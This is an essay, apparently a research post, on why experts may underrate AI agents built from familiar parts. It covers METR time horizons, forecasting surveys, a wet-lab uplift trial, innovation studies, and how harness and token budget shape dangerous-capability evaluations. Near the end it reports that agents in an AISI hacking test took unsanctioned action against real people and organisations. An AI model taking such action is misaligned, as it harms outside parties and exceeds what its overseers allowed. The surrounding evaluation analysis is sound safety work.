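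The survey's participants erred most on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when Epoch AI estimates the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Like the OpenAI employees who guessed how many people would try ChatGPT, they underestimated demand for technology they knew well. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

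### Forecasts of the METR time horizon

METR's time horizon depends much more on agents than most of the measures above do. The current version uses about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found roughly h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

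These are hours of human work, and the agent itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has an even chance of solving every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. METR also uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a suitable harness for each model, so a rise in the horizon can come from the model, the harness or the fit between them.

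The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The increase from 1.5 hours to that figure was 84% of the increase the median expert predicted for the end of the year.

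The experts' median implies a doubling about every 216 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a similar long-run rate, about 210 days, but a faster rate of about 135 days for 2025. At the 2025 rate, the horizon would reach about 5.6 hours by the end of 2026. These rates are for the 50% horizon, but METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. Someone who extended the older, slower trend would have made nearly the same forecast as the experts, whatever they thought of agents and their components.

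Later results suggest that 3.4 hours was too low. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, although METR judged the advance roughly on trend. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

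Faisal doesn't say what success rate the working week refers to. If it is 50%, the 80% horizon would be shorter. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon was a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, which would make it about 7 to 10 hours here. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was closer to a tenth, which would make it about 4 hours. In all these cases, the experts' median for the end of the year is too low.

#### How much of the error could be measurement?

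Estimates of the time horizon are uncertain. A METR researcher found that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing the horizons by a factor of two in either direction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. A consistent error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizon's growth rate is therefore a fairer test of forecasters than its length in hours.

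*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in earlier years may have come from models crossing this range. But the experts in 2026 started from 1.5 hours, well above it, so this can't explain why their forecast was too low.

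People who follow the measure closely have guessed both too low and too high. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By March, when Cotra was working at METR, her prediction looked too low to her, and she expected more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). ryan_greenblatt's error was in the other direction. He had seen fairly strong arguments that the horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 was at little more than 2.

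#### Are experts more pessimistic than generalists?

The panel's fourth wave, in late 2025, included a benchmark of very hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out in a comment that this meant solving five of 15 problems. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The same reader noted that the previous leaders had solved one problem each, but three different problems between them. The benchmark tests programming puzzles rather than long work with tools, so this underestimate is also weak evidence about how experts judge integration.

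In that wave, experts and superforecasters mostly made similar forecasts, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. In the eighth wave, however, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. Even at the older rate of one doubling every 210 days, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time would pass eight hours around September 2027, so both groups expected progress to slow.

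This is the only comparison in which experts were more pessimistic than generalists about agents, as the hypothesis predicts. But the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, who may know no more about harnesses than superforecasters do. To test the hypothesis, the institute would have to look separately at the experts who build or test agents.

#### From benchmarks to real work

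Anyone who applied METR's horizons to everyday work would have expected too much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal tasks. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on these tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

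Using an agent inside a company means integrating it with the company's own code, documents and ways of working. Here the benchmarks made the combined system look much better than it was. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR's tasks are known to be possible and have clear measures of success. If more than a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible or badly explained, even a perfect agent can't succeed on 80% of them. Critics of Naam's comparison have raised the problem of impossible tasks.

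### Two forecasts about biology

Two forecasting studies in biology had opposite results. In one, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test on troubleshooting virology experiments. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers then had virologists take the test and found that language models had already reached the level of a top team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies the model as OpenAI's o3 and dates the result to April 2025.

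These experts knew the subject well. About 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. But they were not AI practitioners, and the test measured a model's knowledge and reasoning, not what someone could build from the model.

The other study concerned people working with AI. The organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, with all the materials but few instructions. Three tasks mattered most: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories often use to carry genes. A random half of the novices could use the internet, and the other half could also use several language models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each group would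 complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

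The percentages correspond to five successful novices without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. They are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6, but they make the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected very unlikely.

The virologists' forecast for novices with AI was the furthest from the result, at about 35 points too high. Their forecast for novices with only the internet was already 23 points too high, so most of their error came from overestimating what beginners can do in a laboratory. For all forecasters together, only about 5 of the 22 points of error came from overestimating novices without AI, and the rest came from expecting AI to help. With just 17 virologists, the differences between the groups are also uncertain. None was statistically significant, although the superforecasters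 had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts, in more than three-quarters of simulated resamplings of the data.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The outcomes are not yet known.

Participants in the AI Digest survey seem to have made the opposite error about biological risk. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that the participants underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But a company's rating reflects caution as well as measured ability, so it may go up before anyone has shown that novices do better in a laboratory. The trial is better evidence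 of what novices could do with the models it tested.

The two studies suggest that people can underrate a component and overrate a combination that includes it. Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test, but overestimated what a novice could do with a model in a laboratory. Neither a general tendency to underrate AI nor a general tendency to underrate combinations can explain both errors.

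### How to test the hypothesis directly

None of these records separates forecasting errors by the source of the advance. A study that did so could start with every resolved question about AI capabilities from several tournaments and panels, including questions about scores that barely rose. For each question, engineers would read descriptions of the best systems at the start and end of the forecast period and estimate how much of the improvement came from integration, without seeing the forecasts or the scores. Where both systems still exist, researchers could measure this instead by running each model in both harnesses.

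The researchers would then calculate how far each forecast fell below the outcome. They would need a common scale, such as the logarithm of the odds for test scores and the logarithm of the hours for time horizons. A simple statistical model of the error E would be:

E = a + b·I + c·P + d·(I × P) + controls

The variable I is the share of the improvement that came from integration, from 0 to 1, and P is 1 for a practitioner and 0 for a generalist. If b is positive, generalists underrate integration more than other advances. If d is positive, that gap is larger for practitioners, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. A positive b with a d of zero would mean that integration is hard for everyone to forecast and that knowing the parts makes no difference.

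The controls matter because benchmarks for agents are often new, and scores on new benchmarks can rise quickly. Forecasters might underrate agents for that reason alone. The study should control for the error that simply extending the trend would have made on the same question, and for the question's difficulty, measured for example by how far scores on similar tests usually stray from their trends.

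The number of questions would limit the study more than the number of forecasters. Suppose errors vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1, and the average errors of practitioners and generalists on the same question correlate at 0.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra error of 0.25 by practitioners on integration, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 50 questions in which integration produced the improvement and 50 in which something else did. The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey together provide nine AI benchmark outcomes, and few of them clearly belong in either group.

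New questions could separate these sources of improvement from the start. Organisers could name one existing model and ask for the best score it will reach in any harness within six months. Since the model's weights can't change, any rise must come from the harness or from how people use it. A matching question would name one harness and ask for the best score any new model will reach in it. The answers could vary widely between benchmarks, since outside harnesses greatly changed scores on ARC-AGI-3, while the choice of harness mattered much less on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Forecasters could easily overestimate or underestimate the scores.

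An experiment could also test whether knowing that the parts are old lowers people's forecasts. Every participant would read the same description of a new system and see the same earlier scores, but a random half would also learn when each component was first published. If that half predicted lower scores, the dates must have caused the difference, and the system's actual scores would show which half was closer.

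## Why might someone who knows the parts underrate the whole?

Experts may forecast less from a system because they know its parts are old. Habits of judgement, career incentives and memories of earlier versions that failed could also lower their forecasts. Each of these would produce a different pattern of error, so knowing which experts are wrong, and about which systems, helps identify the cause. Integration may also need no special explanation, because experts are just as cautious about everything else or because other people misread what they say.

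### Success with an older arrangement

One explanation comes from management research. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes component knowledge, or how each part works, from architectural knowledge, or how the parts fit together. An architectural innovation changes the links between parts but keeps the basic idea behind each part. Suppose a company makes large ceiling fans and a rival introduces a portable fan. The blade, motor and controls are much the same, but the motor now sits in the room next to the blade, so the sizes of the blade and motor and the weight of the housing affect one another in new ways.

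Once an industry has settled on a design, engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together and concentrate on improving each part. Their knowledge of how the parts interact survives mostly as habit. In a fan company, for example, the blade group and the motor group keep talking about whatever mattered in the old product. Engineers also learn what to ignore. The people who design the controls need to know the motor's power but almost nothing about its materials, so they filter out information about materials. And when a problem comes up, engineers first try what worked last time, such as checking the motor and housing when a fan is too noisy.

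These habits save time as long as the design is stable. When the links between the parts change, the two groups still talk, but about the wrong things, and the filters can remove the information that would warn them. A radically new technology is easier to recognise because the old knowledge clearly no longer applies.

Henderson and Clark illustrate this with photolithographic aligners, which are used to make computer chips. An aligner positions a mask carrying a circuit pattern over a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, then shines light through the mask. Henderson and Clark studied the industry for two years, interviewed more than 100 people, and collected the costs and sales of every development project from 1962 to 1986.

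The first commercial aligners held the mask against the wafer. This gave a sharp image, but the contact could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids this by leaving a small gap. Both machines have a mechanism for setting the gap, but a contact aligner uses it only while lining up the mask and wafer, so its precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer during the exposure. That depends as much on how the mechanism connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

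In 1973 Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half of the market for contact aligners, introduced the first one that could also work with a gap between the mask and the wafer. Kasper treated this as a routine extension of its product and changed the mechanism only slightly. When customers complained about accuracy, it blamed errors in their wafer processing, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. Kasper was sure the mechanism was good enough, so it spent little time improving it. Customers rarely used the new mode.

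Then Canon brought out a proximity aligner. A team at Kasper evaluated it and called it "merely a copy" of Kasper's own machine. The team had judged it by the criteria Kasper used for contact aligners. Under those criteria the gap mechanism was unimportant, so the team did not notice that Canon had redesigned it. Kasper's sales kept falling, and the company left the industry in 1981.

Later generations of aligner brought down later leaders. Scanners project the mask's image onto the wafer with mirrors, and steppers use a lens to expose the wafer one small area at a time. These are the firms' shares of all sales of each generation up to 1986:

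| Firm | Contact | Proximity | Scanner | First stepper | Second stepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobilt | 44% | – | under 1% | – | – |
| Kasper | 17% | 8% | – | 7% | – |
| Canon | – | 67% | 21% | 9% | – |
| Perkin-Elmer | – | – | 78% | 10% | under 1% |
| GCA | – | – | – | 55% | 12% |
| Nikon | – | – | – | – | 70% |

GCA, too, first called the machine made by its successor, Nikon, a copy. Nikon's main improvement was in how the optical system fitted with the rest of the machine. GCA's engineers worked in departments organised by component, so few people there had the job of understanding how the parts fitted together.

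Kasper comes closest to a documented case of the hypothesis. Its experts recognised the parts of a rival system from Canon and wrongly concluded that nothing important had changed. But they were also wrong about what was new, because Canon had changed both a part and its links to the others. An AI expert who correctly says that every part of an agent is old has not made that second mistake.

The study also can't show how common such mistakes are. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation, and they did not count the times an established firm correctly dismissed a rival's machine as a copy. They interviewed people in 1987 and 1988, many years after some of the events. Kasper had other problems, including an inaccurate automatic alignment system and several rapid changes of top management.

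A more basic difficulty in applying this to AI is that Canon's engineers also knew what goes into an aligner. Kasper, unlike Canon, had succeeded with an older arrangement of the parts. If the same holds in AI, the people most likely to underrate a new agent are those who have spent years working on an earlier kind of system, for instance by comparing models' answers to single questions. Newcomers who know the parts equally well should judge the agent more accurately.

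### Specialists and a robotic arm

A field experiment with NASA tested whether people who know only some of the parts judge a design differently from people who know them all. For *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?* (2023), Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues recruited 374 people through an online labour marketplace to rate 101 designs in space robotics. Some were experts in robotics or aerospace, some in both and some in neither. Each person rated a random selection of designs for novelty, feasibility and overall quality, and explained the ratings in writing.

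When judging overall quality, experts in one field gave feasibility nearly 30% more weight than the outsiders did. This preference was weaker among experts in both fields. In their comments, experts in one field wrote more about the details of components, while experts in both wrote more about how the whole design would function. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), the published version of the study, reports that experts in both fields saw more novelty in the designs than experts in one field did, but rated their feasibility about the same.

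So specialists seem to look at the parts, while people with broader knowledge look at the whole. But the specialists preferred designs that were feasible and less novel, which should, if anything, make them favor a system made of proven parts. The experiment also didn't measure how well the designs would have worked, so the specialists may have been right to worry about feasibility.

### What researchers get credit for

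Researchers build careers on new results, and those who often review papers for novelty may start to take "nothing new" to mean that a system isn't very capable. If so, experts should underrate a system much more when reviewing a paper about it than when betting on its test score, because the bet pays only for being right about performance.

No study has made that comparison for AI systems, but research on scientific evaluation shows how scientists treat new combinations of existing knowledge. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 773,311 research articles published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list contained a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each new pair added 1 − c to the paper's score, where c measures how similar the two journals are in terms of which other journals are cited alongside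 them, so a pair from distant fields counts for more. About 89% of papers had no new pair and scored zero.

One example is a microscope from 2004. Its inventors put a device for cutting very thin slices of tissue inside the chamber of an electron microscope, so it could photograph the surface, shave off a slice and photograph the next layer. Both devices already existed. Combining them made it possible to trace the connections between individual nerve cells automatically, and revived hopes of mapping the brain. The paper describing the microscope did not reach the most-cited 1% in biology until 2012.

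That delay was typical. In the first years after publication, highly novel papers (the top 1% in their field by novelty score) were less likely to be among the most cited than papers with no new pairs. Their advantage appeared only from the fourth year, and over 14 years their odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 40% higher. Their odds of being highly cited outside their own field were 62% higher, but within it they had no significant advantage even after 14 years. Novel papers also appeared in less prestigious journals than expected.

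This suggests that the people closest to a combination are slow to value it, but the evidence has three limits. Wang and colleagues compared papers that made new combinations with ordinary papers, not with papers that introduced a new technique, so the delay may affect all unusual work. A field may also cite a combination less because the combination is less useful to that field. Finally, the measure detects combinations of distant fields. A typical AI agent joins a language model, a search tool and a loop, which researchers write about in many of the same venues, so a paper about it might well score zero.

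In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied evaluators directly by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 research proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. This gave 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature, which is again a measure of new combinations.

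Evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. In a straight-line model, the score fell by about 2.7 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel, but most of the effect came from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) similarly argues from a study of a professional services firm that organisations prefer to fund projects of intermediate novelty.

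Evaluators therefore seem to prefer work that is new, but not too new. A system built from familiar AI parts would probably fall at the low end of the novelty scale, where a little more novelty earns a higher score. This gives some support to the idea that professional rewards discourage integration, at least when experts decide what to fund.

Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal also scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. Because the assignment was random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts see more of a proposal's flaws, and found some signs that these experts were better at telling the best proposals apart.

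Boudreau and colleagues found no significant sign that the two effects reinforced each other. If knowing a subject well made people especially likely to undervalue new combinations within it, the closest evaluators should have marked down novel proposals more heavily than distant evaluators did. The same comparison would be the interaction term in a test of practitioners' forecasts, and here it was close to zero. The result is not conclusive, because only 689 of the scores had the information needed to analyse novelty, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. But this is one of the few direct tests of the idea that people who know the parts underrate the whole, and it does not support that idea.

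### Judging by an old or weak version

An expert may also be out of date. Someone who tried an agent a year ago, or who has only used a free chatbot without tools, could describe that system accurately but misjudge what is now possible. The error would then come from too little familiarity rather than too much, which reverses the original hypothesis. If this explanation is right, people who use the latest agents every day will make the smallest errors, and most others will correct theirs after an afternoon with a current system.

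In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far academic research lags behind the best available models. They searched a large database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers that tested named models on work in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning or other fields. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They measured capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150.

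The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The papers' lag was growing by about 4 points a year. It is measured at the time of testing, so the results fall further behind while a paper waits for publication and then for readers.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Most papers did not report test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave medians from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points, though these papers may also be more careful in other ways. About 9% of the papers from 2025 apparently tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, but most of those wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit usually counted as GPT-3.5.

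The audit has less information on harnesses because the papers report little about them. Of the papers with full text available that tested models able to use tools, only 5.6% reported on tool use. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. Someone who reads that "AI" fails at a task often can't tell whether the researchers tested an agent or a bare model.

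Gringras and Salahshoor's audit shows that researchers have often tested outdated models, but not that this makes their conclusions more pessimistic. Gringras and Salahshoor had expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best available. They found no such difference. The gap was 0.3 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, with a margin of error that includes zero. Newer models might still have given different results, since nobody reran the tests.

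Many of these researchers are also specialists in medicine or education, not practitioners. Among practitioners, Karpathy's October 2025 forecast about agents fits this explanation poorly, because he was using the coding agents of the time and the better ones did not exist yet. Marcus's comparison of OpenClaw with AutoGPT fits better, since he partly judged a new system by the failures of a similar one from 2023.

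### Adding gains that multiply

Experts may also know the latest version of every part well and still combine their estimates wrongly. When the parts' success rates multiply, adding up the improvements can greatly understate the total gain.

The engineers at Perkin-Elmer, which led the market for scanners, come close to showing how experts can know the parts and still underrate the whole. According to Henderson and Clark, they compared scanners with steppers and correctly forecast how the components of both would improve, but did not see how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would work together to give steppers a decisive advantage. We don't know how they made their forecast, though, and as makers of scanners they may equally have been misled by the same habits as Kasper.

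*Frontier Lag* gives an example that suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a test setup has nine settings, such as the model, the tools and the reasoning mode, and a bad choice for any one of them reduces performance by 10%. If the effects are independent, nine bad choices leave 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the original performance.

Suppose two people predict a system's performance by assuming that the effects of individual changes add up. One starts from the worst setup, sees that fixing one setting raises performance from 39% to 43%, and expects fixing all nine to raise it to about 77%. The true figure is 100%. The other starts from the best setup, sees that spoiling one setting lowers performance by 10 points, and expects spoiling all nine to lower it to 10%. The true figure is 39%. People who add in this way should therefore underrate the gain from combining parts and overrate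 the loss from removing them. Neither outdated experience nor a professional taste for new techniques predicts this reversal. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI practitioners make these errors.

The effects are unlikely to be independent in practice, since good tools may partly make up for a weaker model, or a stronger model for poor tools. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate how nine downgrades could reduce a score on software repairs from 80.8% to 9.9%, but six of the nine steps are interpolated, and several also replace the model with an older one.

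### Explanations that don't involve integration

Experts may underrate all kinds of AI progress. If so, their errors should be as large for a new training method as for a new combination of old parts. The 2022 tournament partly supports this, because its low forecasts were mostly about models without a harness. But general caution can't explain everything, since forecasters overestimated AI on software repairs in 2025 and in the trial with laboratory novices.

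Experts may also judge novelty correctly, only for their audience to mistake the judgement for a forecast, as happened with LeCun's remark about ChatGPT. If this happens often, asking the same experts separately about novelty and performance should make much of the apparent bias disappear. Lane and colleagues asked their evaluators for separate ratings, which other studies could easily do too. Separate questions wouldn't have helped in Kasper's case, because its team failed to see what Canon's machine could do.

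Some experts work for competitors, as LeCun did when he commented on ChatGPT. These experts will probably judge a rival's combination of known components more harshly than a similar one from their own company, and will probably forecast more accurately when they are anonymous and rewarded for accuracy.

Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of self-interest among the medical researchers who evaluated proposals in their study. Evaluators protecting their own work should be especially harsh on proposals very close to it, and harshest if those proposals are also highly novel. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the evaluator's own work, without a sudden drop, and novelty made no extra difference. But these evaluators did not know whose proposal they were reading and had less at stake than an AI executive who talks to reporters. Self-interest also does not explain Kasper well.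 Its team was assessing a competitor on behalf of its own employer, which needed an accurate answer, although pride may have made "merely a copy" an attractive conclusion.

Finally, experts may be cautious because they remember many combinations that failed, and this caution can be reasonable. In the data of Wang and colleagues, highly novel papers had 17% higher odds than ordinary papers of ending up among the least-cited tenth of their field rather than in the middle. They also received about 12% more citations on average, so it would have been wrong to expect every new combination to do worse than ordinary work, even though most did not become great successes.

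Telling reasonable caution from bias requires looking at all of an expert's forecasts together. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 new systems a 10% chance of success. If about ten succeed, the expert was well calibrated. If 20 succeed, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because 20 or more successes would happen only about one time in 500 if the true chance were 10% and the outcomes were independent. Past failures can also become a bad guide when the part that caused them improves, as the model did between AutoGPT and the agents of 2026.

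### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

The simplest explanation, that knowing the parts itself misleads people, has the least support. Canon's engineers knew the parts and built the better machine, and the medical evaluators who knew a subject best were no harder on unusual combinations than the other evaluators. Long experience with an older arrangement is a more plausible cause, but the evidence for it comes from established manufacturers whose whole organisation had grown around one product. AI practitioners change tools every few months and may never form such habits, though they may form them quickly if a standard way of testing models outlasts the models it was designed for.

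Misreading and self-interest can be checked case by case. Misreading explains the most famous remark about ChatGPT, and self-interest may explain many public statements by people in the industry, but neither can explain a low forecast in an anonymous tournament. General caution is harder to distinguish from a specific weakness in judging integration, because nobody has yet sorted a large set of forecasts by what caused each improvement. Perkin-Elmer's mistake fits two explanations equally well.

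An experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers would recruit practitioners who know the parts of a new agent equally well, only some of whom have built earlier agents. Everyone would estimate how reliable each part is and how many tasks the whole agent will complete, then use it for a day and estimate again. If only the experienced builders' forecasts were too low, habits from older systems would be the likely cause. If a day's use corrected the forecasts, the problem was out-of-date experience. If people judged the parts correctly both times but still underrated the whole, they were probably combining their estimates badly. Calculating the combined estimate for them might then help more than another demonstration. A second group would make forecasts about a new model in an old harness. If they underrated it just as much, the participants would be cautious about AI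 in general.

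## What does this mean for tests of dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could carry out a severe harm, such as a cyberattack on a company, or seriously help someone do so. AI companies use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Evaluators who expect little from integration may test a model in a weak harness, see it fail and conclude that it is safe. Those who expect a lot may restrict a useful model because of an attack that nobody outside their laboratory could carry out.

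### What a test result describes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators connect a model to the network through a harness, give it a goal, and let it work until it succeeds or reaches its token limit. They repeat this several times and count how many steps it completes.

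In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit.

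A score like this depends on the model, the harness and the budget, so the share of tasks completed, S(m, h), should be written S(m, h, b), where b is the budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish it.

AISI also estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon on narrower hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller token budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. Two careful teams' estimates for the same models could therefore differ by more than a year of progress only because one team allowed more tokens. Extra tokens don't always help, though.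 On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks gains are largest where an agent can check its own work.

How safely a model behaves in tests also depends on the harness. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three harnesses. The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in results overall, but it had large and opposite effects on some models. In a harness that splits each question among several copies of the model, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on a test of whether models flatter users, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. These benchmarks don't measure dangerous capabilities, but the results give the same reason to test the particular combination of model and harness that people will use.

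### How evaluators stop too early

The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs in a test and how it would perform with better elicitation. In the notation above, it is S(m, h\*, b\*) − S(m, h, b), where h and b are the harness and budget in the test, and h\* and b\* are the best that the people of concern could use. Evaluators know only the second term and have to guess the first. They stop improving the harness when the gain they expect from another week's work no longer seems worth the effort.

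An evaluator who regards a harness as routine engineering expects a small gain from it and stops after the first simple version. The low score then seems to confirm that expectation. Nobody finds out that the expectation was wrong until someone else builds a better harness, perhaps after the model's release.

Even an evaluator without this prejudice can stop too early, because the first improvements to a harness may not change the score. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single error ruins it, and each round of work on the harness raises success per step by two points:

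| Success per step | Chance of finishing all 50 steps | Average steps before the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 92% | 1.5% | 11 |
| 94% | 4.5% | 15 |
| 96% | 13% | 21 |
| 98% | 36% | 31 |

An evaluator who makes 20 attempts with each version will most likely see no successes with either of the first two. The first round of work will then seem to have achieved nothing, although three more rounds like it would bring the success rate to 36%. Counting completed steps, as AISI does, shows the improvement much sooner.

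Reading the record of each attempt also helps. AISI warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would let a model solve more tasks, and that bugs sometimes hinder an agent. If most attempts fail because a command hangs or a file has the wrong format, the evaluator has found a problem that is easy to fix. If the agent has working tools and plenty of tokens but keeps misunderstanding the problem, the low score is better evidence of the model's own limits.

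Money is one good reason to stop testing eventually. Anthropic found its most serious flaw in the operating system OpenBSD after about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview, for less than $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it in advance. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw, an evaluator who pays for 20 runs has a 2% chance of finding it. Safety is another reason, since AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

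### How large should a safety margin be?

Evaluators can't close the gap completely, but they can require a margin between a model's measured ability and the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a company trained a model with compute C and judges that reaching the danger threshold would take 4C. Six months later, someone builds a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of five. The old model now performs like one trained with 5C, which puts it past the threshold without any change to its weights.

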